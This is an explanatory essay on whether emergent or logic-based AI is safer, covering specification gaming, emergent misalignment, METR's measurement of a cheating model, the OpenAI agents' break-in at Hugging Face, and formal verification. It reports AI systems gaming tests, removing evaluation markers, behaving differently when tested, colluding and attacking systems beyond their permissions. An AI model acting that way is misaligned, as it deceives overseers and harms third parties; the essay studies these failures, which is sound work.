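GenProg repairs faulty programs by genetic programming, favouring the versions that pass the most tests. Researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed, and a test that checked whether the output numbers were in order. GenProg evolved a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another experiment, the test compared each program's output with the right answers, stored in text files. Programs got a perfect score when there was nothing to compare, so when one program deleted the files, every program in the population got a perfect score.

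In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average ground speed over ten seconds. He hoped they would evolve legs or move like snakes. Instead, they became tall and rigid and gained speed by falling over. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before he started measuring.

In 1997, Robert Feldt used a simulation to search for software that could control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. He scored each program by how little mechanical stress it put on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. He expected a long search, but programs with almost perfect scores appeared at once. They braked with a force that would have been dangerous on a real aircraft, but the number was too large for the computer to store, so the simulator recorded it as zero.

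A program can also evolve to behave differently when someone tests it. Charles Ofria was studying small programs that copied themselves, and wanted to stop mutations from making them copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he measured the new program's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the program if it copied faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared.

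Ofria then gave the test the same variety of inputs as the normal environment. Some programs evolved to do the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, at random. A program that did them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could copy faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by comparing programs with their ancestors in the normal environment. Selection alone had produced good behaviour that lasted only as long as the test, in programs far too simple to understand that they were being tested. "Risks from Learned Optimization" listed such understanding among the conditions for deceptive alignment.

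The collection also describes an experiment in which Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. They changed which objects were poisonous in every generation so that the networks couldn't inherit the answers. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they could sense. Food and poison always appeared alternately, so a network could do perfectly by eating every second object. This trick stopped working when the researchers put the objects in random order. The experiment is a better example than the story of the network that learned to recognise cloudy weather instead of tanks, which is probably apocryphal.

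Nobody can work out a failure rate from these stories. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists and chose the best from 90 submissions, so the collection leaves out all the runs that went as planned. They report that better tests eventually led GenProg to produce working repairs. The researchers could safely find each loophole by watching a program exploit it, because the worst result was a wasted run.

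The Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents edit their own code, is a more recent case. Language models sometimes claim to have run a test when they haven't. Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that made fewer of these false claims, and wrote a scoring program that detected the claims using markers in the agents' logs. One agent removed the markers, against its instructions, and the scoring program wrongly reported success. People discovered this by reading the changed code. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of malice in the agents they evolved, but they warned that such a system could amplify a fault over many generations if its benchmark didn't measure that fault.

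### A rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries

Lenat's discovery program EURISKO did something very similar about forty years earlier, in readable symbols. It rated the worth of each of its concepts and rules on a scale up to 1,000 and recorded who or what had created it. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the computer with a mind of its own* describes how these ratings changed as EURISKO designed fleets for a space-war game. A weapon called the energy gun started at 500 and fell to 100 as better weapons beat it. At first Lenat was listed as the creator of every concept, but gradually more concepts listed EURISKO's own rules instead.

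One of the first rules that EURISKO invented quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat's team were excited but couldn't see what made it so good. They watched it and found that whenever another rule made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Such tricks were hard to prevent because the rules could modify any safeguard the team wrote into the same program. Lenat finally moved a small part of the code to where the rules couldn't change it. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues similarly suggested giving the system a part that the agents can't change and that can stop the rest.

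EURISKO is usually classed as symbolic AI, but nobody wrote the rule that falsely credited itself. The program found it by searching for rules with high scores, so EURISKO was an emergent system whose rules happened to be readable. Lenat's team could read the rule, which helped them explain what it did, but only after they had watched it run.

### Emergent misalignment

In the cases so far, a system did well on the objective it had but badly on the one its designers intended. Jan Betley and colleagues found a different failure, which they called emergent misalignment. When they trained a model to do one narrow task badly, its behaviour on unrelated questions also changed. *Nature* published their paper in January 2026, about a year after it first appeared.

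Researchers trained GPT-4o further on about 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. In an example from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), the user wants a program that collects alerts only from approved web addresses. The answer supplies a check that looks sensible but would accept "evil-mycompany.com" as part of mycompany.com.

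After this training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. According to Nature Asia, it also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humanity. Some of its other advice was harmful or violent. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct also showed the effect.

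*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls that Betley and colleagues used. In one, the training answers contained secure code. In the other, the code was insecure, but the user had requested it for teaching. Neither produced the effect. Since the second control used the same kind of code, the flaws alone can't explain the result. The model seems to have learned something more general from giving people flawed code they hadn't asked for, though nobody has established exactly what.

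Other researchers soon found that the training data didn't have to be code. In 2025 one group trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises the results, which held across models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Even a very small adjustment to a model's weights was enough to cause misalignment. The affected models could still refuse a direct request for something harmful, so a developer who checked only for refusals might miss the problem.

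How common the effect is depends heavily on the model:

- *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, and misalignment rose on all six benchmarks. The largest increase was 23.1 percentage points, on deception. The paper also cites a study that found no effect at all from insecure code in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B.
- *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared insecure and secure code in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. It used eight open-ended questions and 30 answers to each. Alignment fell in all four models after training on insecure code.
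- A replication that *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites found a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 models whose weights are public, and mostly in the largest ones. Another study found rates well under 1%.

The 20% figure comes from one model on chosen questions, so it is not a general rate for trained systems. But the concentration in large models is concerning, because people are most likely to rely on those.

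The control with teaching requests can also produce misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that Claude had written in response to requests with an educational purpose. The model gave misaligned answers to 0.6% of the standard questions, but to 7.3% when the questions included a reminder of the educational setting. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, the reminder had almost no effect. Developers who asked only the standard questions would have concluded that both models were fine.

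Of these failures, emergent misalignment is the hardest to imagine in a logic-based system. If a programmer had given MYCIN a rule with a dangerous dose for one infection, MYCIN would have given dangerous advice about that infection and anything else that depended on the rule, but it wouldn't have begun to recommend violence. In a neural network, the same weights take part in many different tasks, so a change for one task can spread to others. The researchers caused the original fault deliberately by training on bad data, which a developer could filter out, but they didn't intend the wider effect.

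### Cheating on METR's tests

In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated too much for the measurement to work. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

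| How METR counted attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range of reliable measurement |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR considered none of them robust and relied on other evidence to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Specification gaming had therefore made the test less reliable, as well as the model's work. A developer who can't measure what a model can do will find it hard to decide which safeguards it needs.

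METR was partly reassured because the cheating was fairly open, which suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR said it would worry more if a later model seemed much better behaved, because that model might have learned to evade detection, as Ofria's programs had. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

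### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 tasks that require an agent to exploit a particular software weakness to obtain a secret string called a flag. It ran the test with fewer safeguards than it uses for customers, to find out what the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

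Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of them had never been solved by any of its models. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found a way to leave messages for one another. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later investigated on OpenAI's premises. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they ran their own programs on the company's servers and obtained credentials and some private data.

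Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym, and believed that the scorer would also check whether an agent had obtained its flag in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make this check. According to OpenAI, the attack did nothing to improve the agents' scores.

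The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew still took part soon after finding it. One agent objected to running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted its approval. A few refused and left. These agents could state the rule they were breaking, which is evidence against the hope that a model with a good understanding of human rules will follow them.

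OpenAI named four causes in the agents' behaviour: cheating to get rewards, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from one another. It also found that complex cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced the cheating. In a later account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explains that it first saw the attack mainly as a security problem, but came to see it as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

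The marking scheme may have encouraged this. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays an article in *Fortune*, describes an analysis by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. An agent that couldn't solve a task received the same failing mark whether it admitted this or got caught cheating. Suppose a success scores 1, an honest failure scores 0, getting caught costs $c$, and a cheat succeeds with probability $q$. On average, cheating beats honesty when

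$$q-(1-q)c>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With no penalty, any chance of success makes cheating worthwhile, but with a penalty of 9, the chance has to be above 90%. The July run was a test, so its marks didn't change the models, but a model trained under similar marking may already have a habit of cheating. A penalty is only a partial answer, because it also makes successful concealment more valuable. In an experiment mentioned in the same article, Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for using known loopholes. The model became more willing to break rules in new simulations, and in one cybersecurity exercise it attacked systems outside its task. That looks like emergent misalignment from ordinary cheating, with no need to train the model on a collection of bad code.

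Some of the causes had little to do with how OpenAI built the models. The company reports that its usual instructions and controls for customers can make such break-ins over 100 times less likely. The programs that monitor its models' reasoning weren't running on this test. OpenAI says they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. In late May, a team inside the company had already noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several such warnings. OpenAI paused some training afterwards.

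The outside investigators didn't verify OpenAI's claims about its safeguards, because that was beyond their agreed scope. They spent six days on site, mostly covered one week of activity, and let OpenAI remove confidential information from their report. They had too many transcripts to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been running on that model. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

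### The Therac-25

Hand-written software has done worse harm than this. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987, and at least three died as a result. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who published the standard investigation in 1993, attributed the overdoses they could explain to ordinary programming mistakes.

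At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed the letter for X-ray treatment, noticed the error and quickly changed it to electron treatment. The screen showed the correction, but another part of the program did not register it. The machine then fired the much stronger beam it used to make X-rays, without the metal target that normally stood in the way. The patient received roughly a hundred times the prescribed dose and died five months later. The same mistake happened at the hospital the following month, and another patient died after it.

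The accident in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 had a different cause. While an operator set up a treatment, the program repeatedly added 1 to a stored number and checked the position of the machine's parts whenever the number was not zero. The number had eight bits, so it could go no higher than 255. On every 256th pass it returned to zero, and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the machine could fire with its parts in the wrong place.

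This is the same kind of error that Feldt's programs exploited, in which a number became too large and turned into zero. Nothing in the Therac-25 selected for the error, and it occurred only when an operator's timing was unlucky. But a search for high scores can make a rare fault routine. Feldt's search kept any program that got a better score, so once a program had triggered the error, evolution made it happen reliably.

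Anyone with access to the code of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, could read it, but this did little to protect patients. The manufacturer's safety analysis had ignored the possibility of software errors. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same bug in handling operators' edits, but separate hardware prevented it from harming anyone. The manufacturer left that hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

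The Therac-25 drew no conclusions from a knowledge base, so it wasn't a logic-based AI system, and its accidents don't show how often expert systems fail. There is little evidence about how safe expert systems are, largely because people seldom gave them much power. When XCON made a mistake, for example, a customer's computer order had the wrong parts.

### What the comparison can establish

Sorting the cases by what the faulty part consisted of and by what produced it makes one pattern clear.

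| Case | The faulty part consisted of | It came from | Did the fault raise a score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg's empty list | Readable code | Evolution | Yes |
| EURISKO's rule | Readable symbols | The program's own search | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating | Numerical weights | Training | Yes, unless METR caught it |
| Emergent misalignment | Numerical weights | Training on flawed answers | Not on the unrelated questions |
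| Therac-25 | Readable code | A programmer | No |

Specification gaming can occur in any system that searches for a high score, including a logic-based system that plans its actions that way. Suppose a company gives a hand-written planner the objective of minimising the number of complaints recorded on its telephone line, and the knowledge base includes the fact that a disconnected line records none. The planner can prove that disconnecting the line is the best plan. A manager could read the proof before anyone acted on it, which is a real advantage, but the objective would still be wrong even though every step of the proof was valid.

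This weakens the claim that opaque methods cause this kind of failure, and it means that replacing networks with readable rules wouldn't prevent such failures. Emergent methods do add a great deal of searching, which turns up loopholes that people overlook. For example, a programmer who writes a sorting program by hand will probably never consider returning an empty list.

Emergent misalignment is better evidence of a difference between the methods because it depends on one set of weights serving many purposes. But it shows only that networks can fail in this way. Hand-written programs can fail in ways that networks don't, and nobody knows which kind of failure would do more harm in an AGI.

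Counting incidents can't settle the question, partly because the counts are poor. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, though it had made only 27 of these incidents public. No court has tested the allegation, and the incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. But if the count for one company can vary threefold, totals for a whole method can't be very reliable.

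Failure counts also depend on how much people use each kind of system. Suppose a trained model fails once in 10 million tasks and does a billion of them, while an expert system fails once in 1,000 and does 10,000. The trained model will have 100 failures and the expert system only 10, though the expert system is 10,000 times more likely to fail on any one task. The counts also depend on what a system can do. No expert system of the 1980s could have broken into another company's servers, so the fact that none did isn't evidence that their rules made them safer.

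Researchers could separate these effects by giving several teams the same task, such as choosing which loans to approve, and having some write rules, some evolve readable programs and some train networks. The finished systems would need similar accuracy and the same permissions. Independent testers who didn't know how each system was built would run them in unfamiliar conditions and record how often each failed, how badly, and whether an auditor could find the fault before it caused a failure. They would need about 2,300 tests of each system to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate by the usual statistical standards.

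A second experiment could use a deliberately flawed score, like GenProg's sorting test, and apply the same amount of search to readable programs and to networks. If both exploited the flaw equally often, the search would be the cause. If people noticed the exploit sooner in the readable programs, the difference would measure how much readability helps. A third experiment could put the same bad medical advice into a rule-based system and a language model, then measure how far the damage spread in each.

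All these experiments need a task that both kinds of system can do well, such as assessing loans, choosing antibiotics or scheduling. No logic-based system is good enough at open-ended conversation or long programming projects to compare with a language model, and an AGI would have the most freedom to do harm on tasks like these.

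## Whether proof can make advanced AI safe

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a written specification, with a machine checking each step of the proof. Such a proof can cover every case, while tests only sample a system's behaviour. Testers could easily have missed the fault behind the Yakima accident with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, because the fault appeared on only one pass in 256. A programmer trying to prove that the Therac-25 always checks its parts before firing would have got stuck, because the claim is false. Formal verification has worked very well on some small programs, and several researchers want to use it on AGI.

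### A kernel with a proof

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel has unlimited access to a computer's hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues presented what they believed was the first proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel always behaves as its specification requires.

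They described the kernel at three levels. The abstract specification (A) set out what each request to the kernel should do, without explaining how. The executable specification (E) added the data structures and algorithms, and the C program (C) was the version people would actually use. One level refines another if everything it can do is something the other allows. The team proved two refinements, and a third followed:

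$$E \text{ refines } A,\qquad C \text{ refines } E,\qquad\text{so}\qquad C \text{ refines } A$$

The result holds for any program that runs on top of the kernel, including a malicious one. Much of the work went into more than 150 invariants, which are statements that must be true before and after every request. For example, each entry in a certain list must point back to the entry before it. The team had to show that no operation in the kernel could break any of them.

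Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says the verified part is 7,500 lines of C. The rest of the C code starts the machine up.

| Part of the project, as of 2009 | Size or effort |
|---|---|
| C program | 8,700 lines |
| Proof | 200,000 lines |
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 person-years |
| Proof work specific to seL4 | 11 person-years |
| Proof tools and libraries | 9 person-years |

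Even excluding the work of building the tools, the proof took five times as much work as the kernel. But it exposed 144 defects in the C program, beyond the 16 already exposed by student projects and an adaptation for another processor. Many were simple typing errors or misreadings of the specification, yet they could often crash the kernel or open a security hole.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the kernel's verified code since 2009. In that time, people have found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. The foundation promotes seL4, so it has an interest in reporting a good record, but the code and proofs are public and manufacturers use the kernel in electric cars.

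Doing this for a large system would be much harder. Heiser (2026) writes in *seL4* that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. By that rule, a system 100 times as large would need 10,000 times the work, or 110,000 person-years instead of 11. Dividing it into 100 independent parts would reduce the total to 1,100 person-years, but the parts of a real system are seldom independent.

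Updating a proof when the software changes also takes a lot of work. Klein and colleagues added a simple request to the kernel in a day and adjusted the proof in under a week. A larger set of features, which affected the whole kernel, took one and a half to two person-years to verify. Each step of training changes a neural network's weights, so a proof that depended on their exact values would be out of date after the next step.

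### Where verified systems fail

Klein and colleagues assumed that their compiler, the program that translates C into instructions for the processor, worked correctly. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) showed that this assumption was risky in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They generated random C programs, translated each with several compilers and compared the results. If two results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. For example, a compiler version that came with Ubuntu Linux mistranslated a test of whether 1 is greater than 255, so the resulting program returned true.

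Researchers tested CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. An early version silently produced wrong code because of six bugs in its front end, which the proof didn't cover. Two more bugs arose because CompCert's description of one processor left out a limit on the size of a number. But the researchers found no bugs in the middle part of CompCert, although they found some in that part of every other compiler they tested. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, the researchers had spent six years of computer time testing the newest version without finding any wrong code.

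The seL4 team at first had to assume that the compiler was correct, but later proved that its output matched the C program. They still have to assume that the processor works as its manufacturer describes. According to Heiser, the proofs cover only a single processor core and can't rule out programs leaking information through the timing of their actions.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for faults in three verified research systems that keep copies of data on several servers. They found 16:

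- Eleven were in the code connecting the verified part to the network and disk. One system assumed that a message would always arrive in one piece, and its server could crash when only part of it came. Another assumed that the network never duplicated a message, so a repeated update could overwrite newer data.
- Two were in specifications. Fonseca and colleagues disabled one system's protection against carrying out the same request twice, and the altered program still passed verification. Its developers replied that they had never meant the specification to cover this.
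- Three were in the verification tools. With one of them, if the program that searched for proofs crashed, the tool reported success, even for a program that claimed something false.

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no faults in the verified protocols, the rules by which the servers agree on the data. They found 12 protocol faults in one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. The two groups are too different to compare totals fairly, and three verified prototypes are a small sample. But the evidence is consistent with the record of seL4 and CompCert. Proof greatly reduces faults in the part it covers, and most of the remaining faults are in assumptions about everything else. An AGI acting in the world would depend on far more assumptions than a kernel does.

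### A machine that must prove its own improvements

An AGI might also rewrite itself, so a proof about its first version wouldn't be enough. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a design for this problem, a program with two parts. One part acts in the world, using any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the computer, the rewards, what is known about the environment and the program's own code. The Gödel machine's successors replaced proof with testing.

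The search produces pairs, each consisting of a proposed rewrite and an attempted proof. The machine carries out a rewrite only when it has proved that

$$\text{expected reward if it rewrites now} > \text{expected reward if it keeps its current program}$$

The expected reward that a rewrite must beat includes the value of continuing to search. Suppose a rewrite would bring an expected reward of 105, while waiting for a better one would bring 108 after subtracting the reward lost to the delay. The machine can't prove that it should make the first rewrite, so it keeps looking. Schmidhuber argued that, in this sense, any rewrite the machine makes is the best available given its axioms and resources.

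The machine has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove useful. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that every consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, but lack of time to find proofs would usually be a bigger obstacle. In *AI reflection problem*, an online discussion, a commenter complained that the machine couldn't use RSA, a common method of encryption, without a proof that it is unbreakable, which nobody has. Axioms about how likely RSA is to fail might be enough, but someone would have to supply them and they would have to be right.

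The design has a more basic limit as a safety measure. The proof shows that a change will increase expected reward, so if people chose the wrong reward, the machine will prove that it can pursue that reward more effectively.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

MIRI's researchers studied a related problem. An agent wants to build a successor that is better at finding proofs, and will let the successor take any action it proves is safe. *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, concerns successors far more intelligent than the agent, whose actions the agent can't work out in advance. The agent therefore has to trust the successor's proofs before seeing them.

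Suppose both use the same formal system, F, and let P be the statement "switching off the cooling pump is safe". To trust the successor about the pump, the agent tries to prove "if F can prove P, then P is true". This looks harmless, but Martin Löb showed in 1955 that F can prove it only if F can already prove P. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Gödel's methods allow a sentence to refer to itself. Let L be the sentence "if F can prove L, then P is true".
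2. Suppose F can prove L. Because checking a proof is mechanical, F can also prove that L is provable. From these two facts it can prove P. F can follow this whole argument, so it can prove "if L is provable, then P is provable".
3. Now add the agent's statement of trust, "if P is provable, then P is true". The result is "if L is provable, then P is true".
4. That is L itself, so F has proved L.
5. By step 2, F can now prove P.

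The agent has "proved" that switching off the pump is safe without learning anything about the pump. The same argument works for every other action, including deadly ones. So an agent whose system proves only true statements can't prove that all the safety proofs of a successor using the same system will be right. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013, as *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* recounts.

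The agent could reason in a stronger system that proves F reliable, and build a successor that reasons in F. But that successor would need a weaker system for its own successor, so each generation could prove less than the one before. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* points out that if the agent uses the stronger system for every generation, the same obstacle arises for that system.

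One critic of MIRI's work suggested requiring a proof of safety for each modification. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* makes a similar proposal for programs that inspect and change themselves. This works when the proof is available to check, because the agent can follow its steps to the conclusion. A defender of MIRI replied that the research had started with this obvious strategy. The difficulty appears when an agent has to approve a successor whose later proofs don't yet exist.

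*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. The paper also sketches basic results about when agents that maximise expected utility will preserve their own properties in their successors. So the theorem rules out one kind of complete, advance certainty, which people don't have about their own reasoning either, but it doesn't make safe self-improvement impossible.

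### A world model, a specification and a verifier

More recent proposals apply proof to what an AI does in its surroundings. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee. This guarantee needs three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its environment. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

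Suppose a neural network controls the water level in a tank. Each hour it chooses how much water to add, and a town then uses some of it. If $h$ is the level in centimetres, $a$ is the amount added and $d$ is the amount used, the world model is

$$h_{\text{next}}=h+a-d,\qquad 0\le d\le 5$$

The specification is that the level must stay between 10 and 100. The verifier can prove that it will, provided a small program blocks every action except those for which

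$$15\le h+a\le 100$$

The level stays at 10 centimetres or more even if the town uses the full 5, and at 100 or less even if it uses nothing. The same reasoning applies every hour. If the level is 60 and the network's command would add 45, the program blocks it, because the level could reach 105. The program can do this without anyone knowing what the network has learned or what its goal is.

The network could still flood the tank if the model is wrong. For example, rain might add 3 centimetres when the level is already 100. If the builders could show that conditions outside the model occur in at most one hour in a million, the risk of breaking the specification over a year of 8,760 hours would be at most about 0.9%. This quantitative guarantee is only as good as the evidence for the one-in-a-million figure. The specification may also be incomplete. It doesn't stop the network from wasting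 water, or from encoding a message to another machine in the exact amounts it adds.

According to Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model doesn't have to be complete, but it should cover every effect relevant to the specification. It can allow for more than will really happen, as the tank's model does by permitting any use up to 5 centimetres. Covering those effects is easy for a water tank, but if the specification for an AGI is that it mustn't cause serious harm to people, the relevant effects include what people will do after talking to it.

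### The argument over provable safety

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made the most ambitious case for this approach in *Provably safe systems* (2023), arguing that it is the only way to build AGI that people can be sure of controlling. Their argument depends on the fact that a short, simple program can check a proof even if it took a very intelligent AI to find it. People could therefore ask an AI they don't trust for a program and a proof that the program meets their requirements, and discard the program if the proof fails. The AI can't produce a valid proof of something false, however intelligent it is.

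Tegmark and Omohundro also hoped that AI tools could extract what a neural network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that people could verify. Hardware could then block any program that lacked the required proof.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that proofs are about symbols, while the harms people fear happen in the physical world. Proving that an AI's design for a molecule won't hurt anyone would require a model of the human body far more accurate than biologists have. Even a good model would need precise and current measurements of the situation. Inspectors would also have to keep checking that a physical machine matched its description, so the AI's owner could not simply send someone a proof that the machine is safe, as a mathematician can send a proof of a theorem.

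A supporter of provable safety can reply that engineers don't need to predict everything if they can put a simple barrier in the right place. For example, a DNA synthesiser could make only the sequences on an approved list. Proving that its software obeys the list requires no model of the human body. The synthesiser would reject some useful new sequences, and people would still have to choose the list well and stop anyone from building a synthesiser without the barrier.

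seL4 could provide a similar barrier inside a computer. Its designers have proved that it can keep programs from reading or changing one another's data without permission. A verified barrier might have blocked some of the messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged before attacking Hugging Face, if people had set the permissions correctly. But large AI models run on thousands of processors at once, and seL4's proofs cover one core.

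Dickson's objections are much stronger against Tegmark and Omohundro's broad claim about controlling AGI than against barriers for particular machines. The disagreement is partly about how many dangerous actions have to pass through a point simple enough to guard. Making a pathogen may require a synthesiser, but an AGI could persuade someone to do harm through conversation alone, and nobody knows how to specify a harmful conversation mathematically.

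### Safeguarded AI and Scientist AI

Two projects have tried to turn these ideas into working systems. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 with £59 million, under Dalrymple's direction. In its original plan, advanced AI would help specialists write world models and specifications for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid. A "gatekeeper" would then let the AI doing the job act only within proven limits. If conditions arose that the model didn't cover, a simpler backup system would take over. The plan follows the same pattern as the water tank. Its success depends heavily on whether people can write good models of such complicated systems.

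Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who also joined the ARIA programme, proposed Scientist AI with colleagues in February 2025. It would form many theories to explain its data and answer questions by weighting each theory by its probability. It would have no goals in the world. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea.

One use would be to check the actions of a less trustworthy AI. If $T_1, T_2,\dots$ are the theories and $D$ is the data, the estimated risk of an action is

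$$P(\text{harm}\mid \text{action},D)=\sum_i P(T_i\mid D)\,P(\text{harm}\mid \text{action},T_i)$$

Suppose a theory with a 90% probability predicts that an action will cause no harm, while another with a 10% probability predicts a 30% chance of harm. The total risk is 3%, so a system with a 1% limit would block the action, even though the more likely theory predicts that it is safe.

The Scientist AI approach is more practical than demanding a proof about the physical world, but it gives up much of what makes proof attractive. The Scientist AI would itself be trained, and its probabilities would be a neural network's estimates. Its developers would need reasons to think that training had produced an honest estimator without goals, which is close to the problem they were trying to solve. People could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and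 carrying out each answer.

### Neural networks that write proofs

Proof is already useful for the narrower task of checking what language models write. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step of a proof. Conventional proof tools repair steps that the checker rejects, rank the partial proofs and finish some of the easier parts. The model can make many bad suggestions without harm, because none of them gets into the finished proof.

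This could greatly reduce the work of verification. In February 2026, researchers reported that a similar system had proved about 52% of 660 important theorems from the seL4 project, compared with 27% for earlier attempts. However, people had already formulated these theorems. To verify a new system, someone would also have to write the specification and find the right invariants, so the saving might be smaller.

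Mathematicians can use the same arrangement. In October 2026 OpenAI published a collection of AI-written mathematics manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. If Lean accepts a proof, a reader doesn't need to trust the model, but still has to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. For example, Lean's ordinary subtraction for whole numbers never goes below zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that there is a number that stays the same when you subtract 1, which most readers would take to be false.

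In the same way, a system can game a specification while provably meeting it. The repair program that returned an empty list instead of sorting one could have supplied a valid proof that its output was always in order. A better specification would also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. People can specify this for sorting, but they would struggle to list everything that matters for most of the work they would give an AGI.

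A model that searches for ways to pass the checker may also attack it. The faulty tool found by Fonseca and colleagues accepted a program if the search for a proof crashed. A model trained to get programs accepted might learn to cause this crash every time, so the checker needs to be small, well tested and protected from tampering by the model.

Even a flawless proof checker verifies only that an output satisfies a stated claim. Suppose a bank asks a language model for a program that never lends anyone more than $50,000, and the model supplies one with a valid proof that it obeys this limit. The bank can rely on the limit whatever the model's goals are. But the program may still refuse everyone from certain districts, and the proof doesn't show why the model wrote it that way or what the model would do with access to the bank's accounts.

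## Whether haste or the choice of method raises the risk

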